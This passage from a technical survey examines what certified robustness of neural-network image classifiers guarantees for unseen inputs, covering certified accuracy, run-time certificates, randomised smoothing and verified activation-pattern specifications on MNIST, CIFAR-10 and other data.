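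These figures are rough, and they depend most on the choice of m. Pope and colleagues tested their estimator on artificial photographs generated from at most 10 variables, and it returned values close to 10. This check isn't possible with real images. The estimator also assumes that images are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, which may not be true. Its estimate for MNIST nearly doubles as k rises from 3 to 20.

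The rule could also fail on MNIST, because it applies to distances that are small compared with the size and curvature of the surface, and L-infinity distances on MNIST are close to their maximum of 1. A sharp-edged stroke gives a distance of 1 whether it is one pixel or five pixels out of place, so new images could fill much of the space between existing ones before the distance started to fall. In that case, the table's MNIST figures are too low. They are also too low for unusual handwriting, which has few neighbours in any collection.

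Noise limits how close two photographs are likely to be in the L-infinity norm. Suppose a camera takes two pictures of the same motionless scene, and each of the 3,072 values in each picture has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Most values will differ very little between the pictures, but the largest difference will typically be about 0.05. This is more than the usual radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, so a ball of that radius around one picture would typically not contain the other.

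More data can also lower the limit on the radius. A dataset of billions of handwritten digits would include some 3s that look a lot like 8s, and any such pair closer than 0.737 would reduce the radius that all the balls can share.

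## What a local certificate says about an input outside the training data

Hardly any new images lie inside a verified ball around a training image, but certificates centered on other images can still be useful. Researchers usually certify robustness around held-out test images and use the results to estimate how the network will perform on unseen images. A user can also run the verifier on a new image when it arrives.

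### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Suppose a network classifies 9,300 of 10,000 test images correctly and a verifier proves each of those 9,300 robust at radius 0.1. The certified accuracy is then 93%. If the test images are a random sample of the images the network will receive, and nobody used them to train or tune it, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval for the chance that a new image would also be classified correctly and proved robust is 92.5% to 93.5%. So for about 93% of new images, the network gives the right answer and no change of up to 0.1 per pixel alters that answer.

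The width of this interval depends on the number of test images, not on how far a new image is from the training set. Le and Cao verified 100 images per network. If 93 of 100 were successes, the interval would run from 86% to 97%.

This is the main reply to the complaint that balls around data fail to cover unseen inputs. We can estimate from a test set how often a network will be right on new images, even if none of them falls inside an existing ball. But the verifier adds little for unaltered images, because ordinary test accuracy gives the same kind of estimate without any proofs and is never lower than certified accuracy.

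The estimate is a proportion, so it doesn't show whether a particular new image is among the 93% or the 7%. The estimate also depends on the test images resembling the images in use. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns that this is difficult to guarantee, especially when adversaries are present. Suppose a fifth of the images come from a new scanner with poor contrast, and certified accuracy on those is 20%. Overall certified accuracy then falls to 78%, far below the interval, which accounts only for random sampling error.

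The estimate already allows for an adversary who takes a randomly drawn image and changes its pixels by up to 0.1. It doesn't allow for one who also chooses the image. About one random image in 14 belongs to the 7% without a certificate, so an adversary can collect such images and submit nothing else. (Some of them may be robust all the same, if the verifier was too imprecise to prove it.)

### Running the verifier on the arriving image

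A certificate for the arriving image itself avoids the assumption about the data. Let x be the original image, which the user never sees, and x' the version that arrives after any adversarial change, with ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε. Suppose the verifier proves that the label is constant throughout the ball of radius ε around x'. Distance is symmetric, so that ball contains x, and the network must give x and x' the same label. The argument works for any image, even if no training image is nearby.

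If the proof fails, the system has to abstain and use a fallback, such as a human. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* points out that an attacker can deliberately cause these abstentions. How easily the attacker can do so depends on the robustness radius of the original image x. The ball around an altered version x' can reach 2ε from x, so a complete verifier with enough time is sure to certify every altered version only if the robustness radius of x exceeds 2ε. If the radius is smaller, the attacker can move x halfway towards the nearest differently labelled image. The ball around the result then contains both images, so no verifier can certify it.

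On MNIST, the best certified training gives 94% of test images a certified radius of 0.3, so an attacker limited to changes of 0.15 can't force an abstention on any of those images. Preventing abstentions under changes of 0.3 would require a radius above 0.6, but the uniformly grey image limits the radius to less than 0.5 for at least nine of the ten digits. An attacker allowed changes of 0.3 can therefore force an abstention on every image of those nine digits, for any network.

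Speed is the other difficulty, because a verifier that needs minutes per image is useless for most live systems. One solution is to do the slow part in advance, as in the certifier from Tobler et al. (2025), *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. It computes Lipschitz bounds once, which limit how fast the network's outputs can change with the input, and then only has to compare each new image's outputs with those bounds. Another option is to run strong attacks on each new image and accept it if they all fail. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) evaluates attacks for this purpose and notes that they can be very accurate but give no formal guarantee.

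Attackers can also target a certifier that runs on live inputs. Tobler et al. found that an earlier certifier accepted any image for which all the network's scores were equal, and certified it at every radius, even though such an image lies exactly on the boundary between classes. Anyone who knew the network's weights could find one by gradient descent, and the attack worked on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that exploit rounding errors instead. They find adversarial examples inside the certified radius in 15% of attempts on an MNIST network when ordinary software computes the distances. Rounding the verifier's intervals outwards prevents this.

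### Radii as a warning sign

The size of the certified radius can also help a user decide whether to trust an answer. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues compared the radii of images that a network classifies correctly with those of images it misclassifies and of adversarial examples. They made the adversarial examples with FGSM, which changes every pixel by a fixed amount in one step, and with Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump, which search for the smallest change that alters the network's answer.

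On a small convolutional network with 98.62% accuracy on MNIST, the average certified radius was 0.0175 for correctly classified images and 0.0064 for misclassified ones. It was 0.0055 for FGSM examples with changes of 0.1, 0.0021 for Carlini-Wagner examples and 0.0011 for HopSkipJump examples. These averages come from only ten images per category, but the pattern was the same on all 31 MNIST networks in the comparison.

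Liu and colleagues therefore propose rejecting any image whose certified radius is below a threshold. For the same network, the table gives the percentage of images rejected in each category, based on 100 images each:

| Threshold | Correct | Misclassified | FGSM, 0.1 | Carlini-Wagner | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 | 14 | 17 | 48 | 91 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 49 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.010 | 3 | 75 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
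| 0.014 | 13 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

This check needs only one verifier call per image, which took about a quarter of a second. A complete verifier took 11 seconds per call on a much smaller network.

The gain is modest for natural images. The network misclassifies 138 of 10,000 unaltered test images. A threshold of 0.010 would reject about 104 of these, along with roughly 296 correctly classified ones, so about three in four rejections would be unnecessary. Accuracy on the remaining images would rise from 98.6% to 99.6%.

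The check is weaker against adversarial examples than these results suggest. The FGSM examples differ from their originals by 0.1, ten times the threshold, so a certificate at 0.010 doesn't reach the original image and can't rule out tampering. Carlini-Wagner and HopSkipJump examples have tiny radii because these attacks stop just beyond the boundary between two classes. An attacker who knew about the check could keep going until the radius was large enough. Consistent with this, FGSM examples with changes of 0.1 have larger radii than those with changes of 0.05. Liu and colleagues believe that adversarial examples with large radii are hard to find on an accurate network, but they ran no attacks designed to get past the check.

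The check is also much weaker on CIFAR-10. The three CIFAR-10 networks were only 65% to 74% accurate, and their average radii for correctly classified images were between 0.0008 and 0.0025, less than one grey level. FGSM examples with changes of 0.1 had average radii as large or slightly larger. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write that their observation holds on every network they trained.

### Cheaper certificates that hold on average

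For large networks, the usual way to certify an arriving image is randomised smoothing. The classifier adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class would get a share p of all possible votes, then moving the image by a Euclidean distance r leaves that class with a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label can't change as long as this share is above one half. With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the winning class needs more than 61% of the votes. Estimating p reliably takes about 2,000 runs of the network for every image.

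In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) avoid most of this work by replacing the certificate with a proxy. The proxy adds noise to the image once and approves it if the score of the predicted class exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they collect 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the network will receive and run the full certificate on each. A false approval can only happen on an image that the full certificate rejects, so they choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy approves such images rarely enough. This guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of all inputs are approved by the proxy even though an adversary can change their label.

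The limit on false approvals becomes very strict as the radius grows. To keep the rate below 5% after a change of size r, the rate on unaltered calibration images must stay below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). For σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and less than 0.1% at r = 0.75. As a precaution, the calibration rule adds one false approval to the count, so with 500 images it cannot establish a rate below 1 in 501, or 0.2%. That probably explains why Zargarbashi and colleagues give no result for this version of the proxy at r = 0.75.

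At r = 0.14, full smoothing certifies 70% of ImageNet photographs, using 2,000 network runs per image. The proxy approves 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of which determine the label. At r = 0.5, the proxy approves 29%, compared with 55% for full smoothing. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3% at r = 0.14. It reached 5.8% in one test on another network, which is consistent with the guarantee because the guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration images.

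All these radii are Euclidean, and they are small when converted to the L-infinity norm. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.00036, less than a tenth of a grey level, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.14.

The proxy also loses the main advantage of run-time certification. A true certificate holds for an image from any source, while the proxy's guarantee requires the original images to follow the same distribution as the calibration set. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can exceed 5% for some classes and that the proxy must be recalibrated if the data shifts. The proxy's certified accuracy at this radius is 48.5%, compared with 41.2% for the best deterministic verifier they cite, which provides a proof for every image it certifies.

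### Stable answers can be wrong

A run-time certificate can't use the true label, because nobody knows it yet. The proof shows only that the network's predicted label is constant near the image. A network that labels every image as a 7 would pass the check on every input at every radius.

On ImageNet, full smoothing at r = 0.14 certifies 70.1% of the images, but only 56.1% are both certified and correctly classified, so one certified answer in five is wrong. For a larger network at r = 0.25, the figures are 79.0% and 55.2%, so three certified answers in ten are wrong.

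A certificate computed at run time guarantees only that the classifier's label is stable around the input. A digit classifier that receives a handwritten letter K may label it as a 4 with a large certified radius, and the certificate would still be valid. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* argues that when a system certifies each output at run time, a shift in the data can no longer create a false sense of security, but this is true only of the label's stability.

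How often certified answers are right must again be estimated on a labelled test set. The four-in-five figure for ImageNet is such an estimate, and it depends on the same assumptions as certified accuracy. A user who receives a certified answer therefore has a proof that small changes to the input wouldn't alter it, but only statistical evidence that it is correct.

### From training images to test images

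Adversarial and certified training enforce robustness only around training images. Much of that robustness carries over to test images on MNIST, where certified accuracy is 94%, but on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 the best certified accuracy is only about 40%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested whether robustness fails on the test images that are furthest from the training data. They didn't measure distance in pixels. Instead, they passed each image through a network and recorded the outputs h(x) of one of its last layers, which describe the image's features. The distance of a test image t from the training set is then its average Euclidean distance to the five training images with the most similar features:

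D(t) = (1/5) · Σ ‖h(t) − h(xᵢ)‖₂

The attack succeeded on 6.4% of the test images that adversarially trained networks classified correctly on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), 9.7% on MNIST and 37.9% on CIFAR-10. Within each dataset, the success rate tended to rise with the distance D. The trend was similar with features from an ordinary network, and on CIFAR-10 it held for 5 to 1,000 neighbours. It also appeared on traffic signs and on a CIFAR-10 network with certified training.

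This doesn't prove that distance causes the vulnerability. An image with unusual features may be hard to classify, and therefore lie close to a boundary between classes, however many similar images the training set contains. The comparison between datasets is even weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues allowed changes of 0.3 on MNIST but 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, and by their normalised measure of distance, Fashion-MNIST test images are slightly further from their training set than MNIST test images.

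In a second experiment, they made small changes to the contrast and brightness of test images and then attacked the results. People can still read the altered digits easily, and the networks still classify them correctly. Zhang and colleagues call such images blind spots if an attack then succeeds with a small change. The table shows the results for one mild alteration, which turns black into a very dark grey of 0.1 and leaves white as it is. The attack on the altered images had a 10% smaller allowance, to make up for their lower contrast:

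| Training method | Dataset | Accuracy, original / altered | Attack success, original | Attack success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | MNIST | 98.2 / 98.5 | 9.7 | 82.5 |
| Adversarial | Fashion-MNIST | 86.1 / 86.2 | 6.4 | 56.0 |
| Certified (L-infinity) | MNIST | 97.5 / 97.4 | 2.2 | 80.7 |
| Certified (L-infinity) | Fashion-MNIST | 79.1 / 79.2 | 6.9 | 65.2 |
| Certified (Euclidean) | MNIST | 98.7 / 98.4 | 12.2 | 45.6 |
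| Certified (Euclidean) | Fashion-MNIST | 88.5 / 87.8 | 31.4 | 62.9 |

All the certificates here are correct. In the third row, the allowance on the original images is 0.1. The alteration also changes pixels by at most 0.1, so if an original image is certified at that radius, its greyer version lies inside the ball and must keep its label. This helps explain why accuracy hardly changes. But an attack on the greyer version can end up as far as 0.19 from the original, where the certificate no longer applies. A verifier run on the greyer images would have rejected most of them, so certified accuracy measured on the original test set would badly overstate the network's robustness on images from a scanner that renders black as dark grey.

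Distance from the training data doesn't explain this collapse well. Zhang and colleagues found that even stronger alterations changed the images' distances in feature space too little for reliable detection. A simpler explanation is that the networks learned to ignore changes of a certain size to a black background. On a grey background, the attacker starts closer to the brightness at which the network detects a stroke.

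### Bounds on test error

A theorem by Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, derives a bound on test error from robustness around training examples. First, divide the space of all labelled inputs into K cells without looking at the training data. Suppose that whenever a training example and another labelled input share a cell, the network's losses on the two differ by at most η. (The loss here is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.) Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

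|test error − training error| ≤ η + √( (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n )

The proof uses the share of training examples in each cell to estimate the chance that a new input will land there. The square-root term bounds the total error of those K estimates. Within a cell, the network does about as well on new inputs as on the training examples.

Local robustness makes η zero if every training image has a robustness radius above γ and each cell contains a single label and is at most γ across. A new image that shares a cell with a training image then lies within the training image's robustness radius and has the same true label, so the network is right about both or wrong about both.

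With 60,000 training images, the bound is below 1 only if the number of cells, K, is below about 43,000. Two different images with only black and white pixels are always at distance 1, so they need separate cells for any γ below 1. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, such images of MNIST size. Setting γ = 0.3 requires dividing each pixel's range into four parts, which gives about 10⁴⁷³ cells once the ten labels are included. The theorem then bounds the difference between test and training error by about 10²³⁴, which is uninformative because the difference can't exceed 1.

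Dividing up only the natural images would reduce K, but the bound would still be useless. Everything it implies about a new image comes from the training images in the same cell, and two images in a cell 0.28 across are at most 0.28 apart. Almost no MNIST test image is that close to a training image, so nearly all would land in cells with no training images.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is necessary and sufficient for a learning method to generalise. It only requires the average loss on a typical test set to be close to the average loss on the training set. A network with an adversarial example right next to every image can satisfy this requirement, so the result doesn't show that local robustness is necessary for good test accuracy.

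Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, greatly reduced the cost of having many cells. In their version, the number of cells that contain training examples, T, takes the place of K, which now appears only inside a logarithm. For a loss of 0 or 1, the square root becomes

(√2 + 1) · √( T ln(2K/δ) / n ) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n

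With 10⁴⁷³ cells, n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 1,093. The expression is then below 1 only if all the training images fall into five or fewer cells, but the ten digits need at least ten cells. Most MNIST training images would be the only image in a cell of this size.

Larger cells solve the counting problem, but they usually contain some images that the network gets right and others that it gets wrong. Just one such cell can raise η to 1 if it contains a training image. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, tried three ways to avoid this. The first computes η separately for each cell and averages the results, weighting each cell by its share of the training data. The second also replaces the largest difference in loss within a cell with the average difference. The third uses the network's average error in each cell.

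They computed the bounds for 20 networks trained on ImageNet, with 10,000 cells. The table shows the least and the most accurate network:

| | ResNet18 | Swin Transformer B V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual test error | 0.302 | 0.159 |
| Bound by Kawaguchi and colleagues | 1.527 | 1.345 |
| Largest difference in each cell | 1.527 | 1.342 |
| Average difference in each cell | 0.917 | 0.551 |
| Average error in each cell | 0.625 | 0.444 |

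The second and third versions gave bounds below 1 for all 20 networks. The first, the only one that uses worst-case robustness as a verifier does, gave bounds above 1 for all of them. Than and colleagues' figures imply that, for the Swin network, cells with 99.7% of the training images contain both right and wrong answers.

The two informative bounds also require labelled images from outside the training set. Than and colleagues use ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to estimate the errors within the cells. The Swin network's error can already be estimated directly from those images as 15.9%, plus or minus about 0.3 percentage points, while the tightest bound only shows that the error is at most 44.4%.

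## Specifications that reach unseen inputs

Verified balls around training images contain almost no new images, and running a verifier on each new image repeats the work. Another approach is to prove the label once for a region that contains most new images of a class. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that most attempts to specify correct behaviour depend on the data manifold, the distribution of inputs that a network will receive in use. For handwritten digits, researchers have to estimate a region for each class from either the network's internal states or labelled data.

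### From training images to an activation pattern

Geng and colleagues base their specifications on the network's internal states. Each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive for a given image, so each image produces a list of states, one per neuron. Images that are far apart in L-infinity distance can still produce similar lists. A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels. Moving a stroke by one pixel may put the image at distance 1 from the original, but the sum barely changes if neighbouring pixels have similar weights.

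A neural activation pattern lists some neurons that must be active and others that must be inactive. For the digit 1, Geng and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run the network on every training image of a 1 and record which neurons are active.
2. For each neuron, compute the share of these images that activate it. If the share is at least δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be active. If it is at most 1 − δ, the pattern requires the neuron to be inactive. Otherwise the neuron is free.
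3. Ask a verifier whether every input that follows the pattern gets the label 1.

Suppose there are 1,000 training images and δ is 0.99. A neuron that 995 of them activate must be active, a neuron that only 4 activate must be inactive, and a neuron that 600 activate is free. With Fⱼ(x) as the network's score for digit j, the verifier has to prove that

F₁(x) − Fⱼ(x) > 0 for every x that follows the pattern and every j other than 1

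This condition contains no reference image and no radius.

Lowering δ makes the region smaller. The pattern then fixes more neurons, since each requires less agreement among the training images, and fewer inputs follow it. The region is largest at δ = 1.0, where the pattern fixes only the neurons on which all training images agree. Because δ applies to each neuron separately, considerably fewer than 99% of the images may follow the whole pattern at δ = 0.99. An image fails to follow it if just one of several hundred neurons is in the wrong state.

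Fixing neurons also makes the proof easier, because a complete verifier no longer has to split the problem on them. For a neuron with input z and output y, Marabou replaces the ReLU with y = z and z ≥ 0 if the pattern fixes the neuron as active, or with y = 0 and z ≤ 0 if it fixes the neuron as inactive. In the four-layer MNIST network, the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 fixes 745 of 1,024 neurons, which leaves 279 that might need splitting.

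### Six neurons and twenty points

Geng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of six neurons that classifies 20 points in a plane, ten green and ten red, without error. The points produce only five different lists of states (+ is active, − is inactive):

| Class | Neuron states | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Green | + − − + − + | 8 |
| Green | + + − + − + | 2 |
| Red | + + − − + − | 7 |
| Red | − + − − + − | 2 |
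| Red | + + − − + + | 1 |

The green points differ only on the second neuron, so their pattern at δ = 1.0 is (+, \*, −, +, −, +), where \* marks a free neuron. The red points differ on the first and last neurons, so their pattern is (\*, +, −, −, +, \*). The paper swaps the fourth and fifth signs of the red pattern by mistake, and no red point would follow the printed version. No input can follow both the green and red patterns, because the fourth neuron must be active in one and inactive in the other.

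In a two-dimensional input space, a first-layer neuron is active on one side of a straight line and inactive on the other. Fixing the states of several such neurons leaves a polygon, which can stretch to the edge of the input space. The boundaries of neurons in later layers bend, and leaving a neuron's state open joins the areas on both sides of its boundary, so the region can also be concave. In this space, an L-infinity ball is always a square, and the nearest point with a different label limits its size in every direction.

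Suppose the label changes across the diagonal x₁ = x₂ and a green point lies at (0.52, 0.50). The point (0.51, 0.51) is on the diagonal, so a ball around the green point with a radius above 0.01 would include points with a different label. A neuron that computes x₁ − x₂ is active everywhere below the diagonal. A pattern that requires this neuron to be active therefore covers both the green point and (0.9, 0.1), which is 0.4 away.

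### How many test images follow the patterns

Geng and colleagues used Marabou to prove that every possible image that follows the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 0.99 gets the label 1. The 84% MNIST coverage in the paper's abstract is for this pattern alone, and every other digit has lower coverage.

Of the 8,865 test images of other digits, 6,856 follow the pattern for their own digit, or 77%. The share ranges from 71% for 8s to 82% for 9s. Over all ten digits and four values of δ, the counts add up as follows:

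| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Cases of a test image following another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

At δ = 1.0, the pattern for the digit 1 covers 1,124 of the 1,135 test images, or 99%, but it fails verification. Even within 0.2 of one training image, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern and get the labels 0, 2, 8 and 9. Marabou had timed out on label 9 when it searched the whole ball without the pattern. The ball must contain the same counterexample, so fixing neurons helped Marabou find it.

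Geng and colleagues also checked whether an input can follow the patterns of two digits at once. They could construct such an input for every pair of digits at δ = 1.0, but proved that none exists for any pair at δ = 0.99. The 7,815 images and the 24 images in the second row of the table therefore don't overlap, so 7,839 of the 10,000 test images follow exactly one pattern. That pattern is the wrong one for 0.3% of them, and the other 2,161 test images follow no pattern.

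These figures count images that follow a pattern, but the paper gives a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. Its results rule out such a proof for the digit 9, at least on the four-layer network. In a separate experiment at δ = 0.99, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but gets the label 4. The 78% figure for all ten digits is therefore higher than the share of test images that the paper verified.

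### Patterns combined with balls

When a pattern can't be verified by itself, a verifier can try to check only the inputs in a ball that follow it. Geng and colleagues tried this on the seven MNIST images from the 2021 competition that had known adversarial examples. Restricted to inputs that follow the pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou verified all seven images at radius 0.05 and six at 0.3.

The adversarial examples are still inside those balls. The proof excludes them because they don't follow the pattern, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that do. This radius of 0.3 is therefore not comparable to the 0.3 that certified training achieves on MNIST, where the guarantee covers every input in the ball.

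The results on CIFAR-10 are weaker. The network is convolutional and has 2,568 ReLU neurons, and no pattern exists at δ = 1.0. Geng and colleagues again chose seven images with known adversarial examples. For each one they checked a single wrong label, the next class in the list, instead of all nine. The table gives the number of images, out of seven, for which the proof succeeded:

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
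|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Lowering δ makes the regions smaller, so more proofs succeed. On MNIST, only 8% of test images follow their digit's pattern at δ = 0.90. If CIFAR-10 behaves similarly, the three proofs at radius 0.12 apply to regions that exclude most natural images. Balls of that radius would contain very few natural images anyway, since almost no CIFAR-10 test image is within 0.098 of a training image.

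### Removing redundant neurons

A mined pattern fixes every neuron on which the training images agree, whether or not the proof needs it. Each unnecessary requirement can exclude natural images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* therefore starts from a verified pattern, frees one neuron and runs the verifier again. If the proof fails, the method restores the requirement. It then repeats the test on the next neuron.

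One pass is enough because freeing neurons only enlarges the region, so if freeing one lets in a counterexample, freeing others later can't remove it. At the end, freeing any remaining neuron would break the proof, and in this sense the pattern is minimal. Trying the neurons in a different order may give a different minimal pattern. A neuron also stays in the pattern if the verifier reaches its five-minute limit, so the result may contain neurons the proof doesn't need.

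The full pass needs about 700 verifier calls per digit, which could take up to 63 hours. A faster version frees random batches of neurons and needs about 30 calls. A third method needs about 20 calls and uses adversarial examples to choose which neurons to keep. Suppose the pattern (1, 0, \*, 1) is verified, with 1 for active, 0 for inactive and \* for free, and an adversarial example has the states (1, 0, 1, 0). They disagree only on the fourth neuron, so that neuron has to stay, because freeing it would admit the adversarial example. If they disagree on several neurons, at least one of these must stay, and the method keeps them all.

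The table gives the number of fixed neurons and the share of test images covered for three digits, on the four-layer network:

| Method | Digit 0 | Digit 1 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 (71.5%) | 745 (70.1%) | 712 (75.2%) |
| One neuron at a time | 480 (98.8%) | 491 (98.6%) | 506 (97.5%) |
| Random batches | 532 (93.0%) | 559 (93.7%) | 562 (93.6%) |
| Adversarial examples | 618 (81.3%) | 630 (85.5%) | 699 (84.1%) |

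For the digit 1, the 2023 paper's pattern at δ = 1.0 failed verification. Lowering δ to 0.99 made the proof possible but excluded a large share of the test images the pattern had covered. The minimal pattern, which keeps only the neurons the proof requires, covers nearly as many test images as the pattern at δ = 1.0.

The follow-up also reports that balls of radius 0.2 contain none of the MNIST test images, a count that was missing in 2023. This agrees with the estimate from random labels that balls of radius 0.28 contain at most two.

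The mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 84% of the test images in the 2023 paper but 70.1% in the follow-up, which doesn't explain the difference. An appendix covers the other seven digits, but the one-neuron-at-a-time results for six of them are identical to those for 0, 1 or 4, almost certainly because of a copying error.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* also estimates that the volume of the region for the digit 4 grows by a factor of about 10⁹. In 784 dimensions, a box grows this much when each side lengthens by only 2.7%, yet coverage rises from 75% to 97%.

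On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which consists of medical measurements, a network with 128 neurons is 95.61% accurate. Its minimal patterns for the two classes fix 31 and 32 neurons and cover 95.35% and 94.37% of the test cases in their respective classes, up from about 80% for the mined patterns. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 114 cases. The network would then classify 109 cases correctly, and the patterns would cover 108 of those.

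### The aircraft example

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take in the positions and speeds of two aircraft and give one of five advisories, among them "clear of conflict" and "weak left". *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* looks at head-on encounters and plots the region in which the advisory is "weak left", which has an irregular shape. The paper compares how much of it different specifications cover:

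| Specification | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
| Patterns learned separately around each point | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern from all points in the region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern without redundant neurons | 32.43% |

A pattern learned from a single point fixes the state of every neuron. Learning one pattern from three points frees the neurons whose states differ between those points, which joins neighbouring pieces of the input space. One shared pattern can therefore cover more of that space than three separate patterns.

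Only the first three rows use the same data, so the fairest comparison is between 4.23% and 10.61%. The last two rows use points from the entire region, and balls around all of those points would also cover much more than 4.23%. Enough small squares can fill almost any shape in a plane, but filling a region this way is not feasible with 784 pixels.

The 2025 conference version of *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* has a different plot, in which removing redundant neurons raises the coverage from 21.37% to 54.43%. In both versions, a large part of the region has no guarantee.

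### Regions built from labelled data

Other methods build regions without using the internals of the network they verify. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) groups labelled inputs with k-means, which divides points into k clusters around k centres. It starts with as many clusters as there are labels, then runs k-means again within any cluster that contains several labels, until every cluster has only one. Each cluster's centre and the distance from it to the furthest member then define a candidate region.

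The verifier checks each region against one wrong label at a time, so a region can get a partial guarantee. For a network that classifies traffic lights, it may be enough to prove that a green light is never labelled red, even if it is sometimes labelled yellow. On MNIST and ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues found several regions safe against every wrong label and others safe against only some.

A ball is better centred on a cluster's average than on one of its members. Two images drawn independently from the same cluster have a mean squared Euclidean distance twice that between an image and the cluster's average, so the average is typically about 30% closer to a new image than another member is. This advantage disappears where classes are interleaved, because the repeated splitting then leaves clusters with very few members, and the average of a one-image cluster is just that image.

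Gopinath and colleagues cluster all the labelled inputs they have, including the test set. The regions are built to contain those inputs, so the test images can't show how many new inputs would fall inside. Measuring this would require images held back from the clustering.

Researchers have measured this more directly for text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, consider a chatbot that must recognise when a user asks whether it is human, a question people can phrase in many ways. An embedding turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a verifier can prove that every point in some region of the embedding space gets the same label. But most points in the space don't correspond to any sentence, so a verified region may contain few sentences or none.

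Casadio and colleagues call the share of regions that pass verification "verifiability", and say that a region with few or no sentences in it has low "generalisability". Using balls around the embedded sentences means trading one for the other, as it does with images, because smaller balls are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen inputs.

They instead generate variations of a sentence, embed them, and enclose the embeddings in a box whose sides can have different lengths. They also rotate the box to fit the points more closely. Suppose three variations have the embeddings (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). An upright box around them is the full unit square, most of which is far from any of the three, but a rotated box can be a thin strip along the diagonal. The tightest convex shape around the points would fit better still, but computing it exactly isn't feasible in high dimensions.

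In experiments by Casadio and colleagues, the fitted boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen sentences. They compared volumes and attribute part of the gain to the size of the boxes and part to their shape. However, they measure coverage with sentences that a program generates by altering known ones. A new user's question may be further from the known sentences than these variations are.

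The same method would not work on raw MNIST pixels. An upright box around thousands of 7s would allow almost any brightness in the middle of the grid, so it would also contain other digits. Embeddings help because they can place sentences with similar meanings close together, but they can also place sentences with different meanings close together. When Casadio and colleagues used a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was a question about whether someone enjoys conversation. If that sentence's embedding falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that it gets the wrong label.

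### What a verified pattern leaves open

DeepSafe's regions depend only on the data, whereas an activation pattern comes from the network being verified. A proof about a pattern shows that all inputs with that pattern get the same label but, like a run-time certificate, it can't show that the label is right. If a network mistakes 7s with a very short top bar for 1s, these 7s may activate the same neurons as real 1s, and the proof then guarantees that the network will label them all as 1s.

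Geng and colleagues show a test image that follows the pattern for 1 although its label is 7. They attribute this to a wrong label, since people would also read the image as a 1. They may well be right about this image, but the fact that an image follows the pattern doesn't show whether the label or the answer is wrong. They also describe the pattern as verified, but in their counts eight images of other digits follow the pattern at δ = 1.0, where verification fails, and none follow the verified pattern at δ = 0.99.

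High coverage alone is also weak evidence that a network-derived region is a good specification. For example, the set of all inputs that the network labels as 1 contains every test image of a 1 that the network classifies correctly, but it is worthless as a check on the network because every input in it gets the label 1 by definition. The region of a verified pattern always lies inside this set, and each neuron that the minimal method frees expands the region within it. On the breast cancer data, the patterns and the network's correct answers differ by one test case.

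Only labelled images can therefore provide evidence that inputs following a pattern really belong to the class. For the digit 1 at δ = 0.99, none of the 8,865 test images of other digits follows the pattern, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about one in 3,000 new images of other digits would. As with certified accuracy, this assumes that the new images resemble the test set.

It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the images. The proof ensures that a 1 altered to get the label 8 no longer follows the pattern for 1. It doesn't prevent someone from altering an 8 until it follows the pattern for 1, in which case the network's wrong answer would come with a valid proof.

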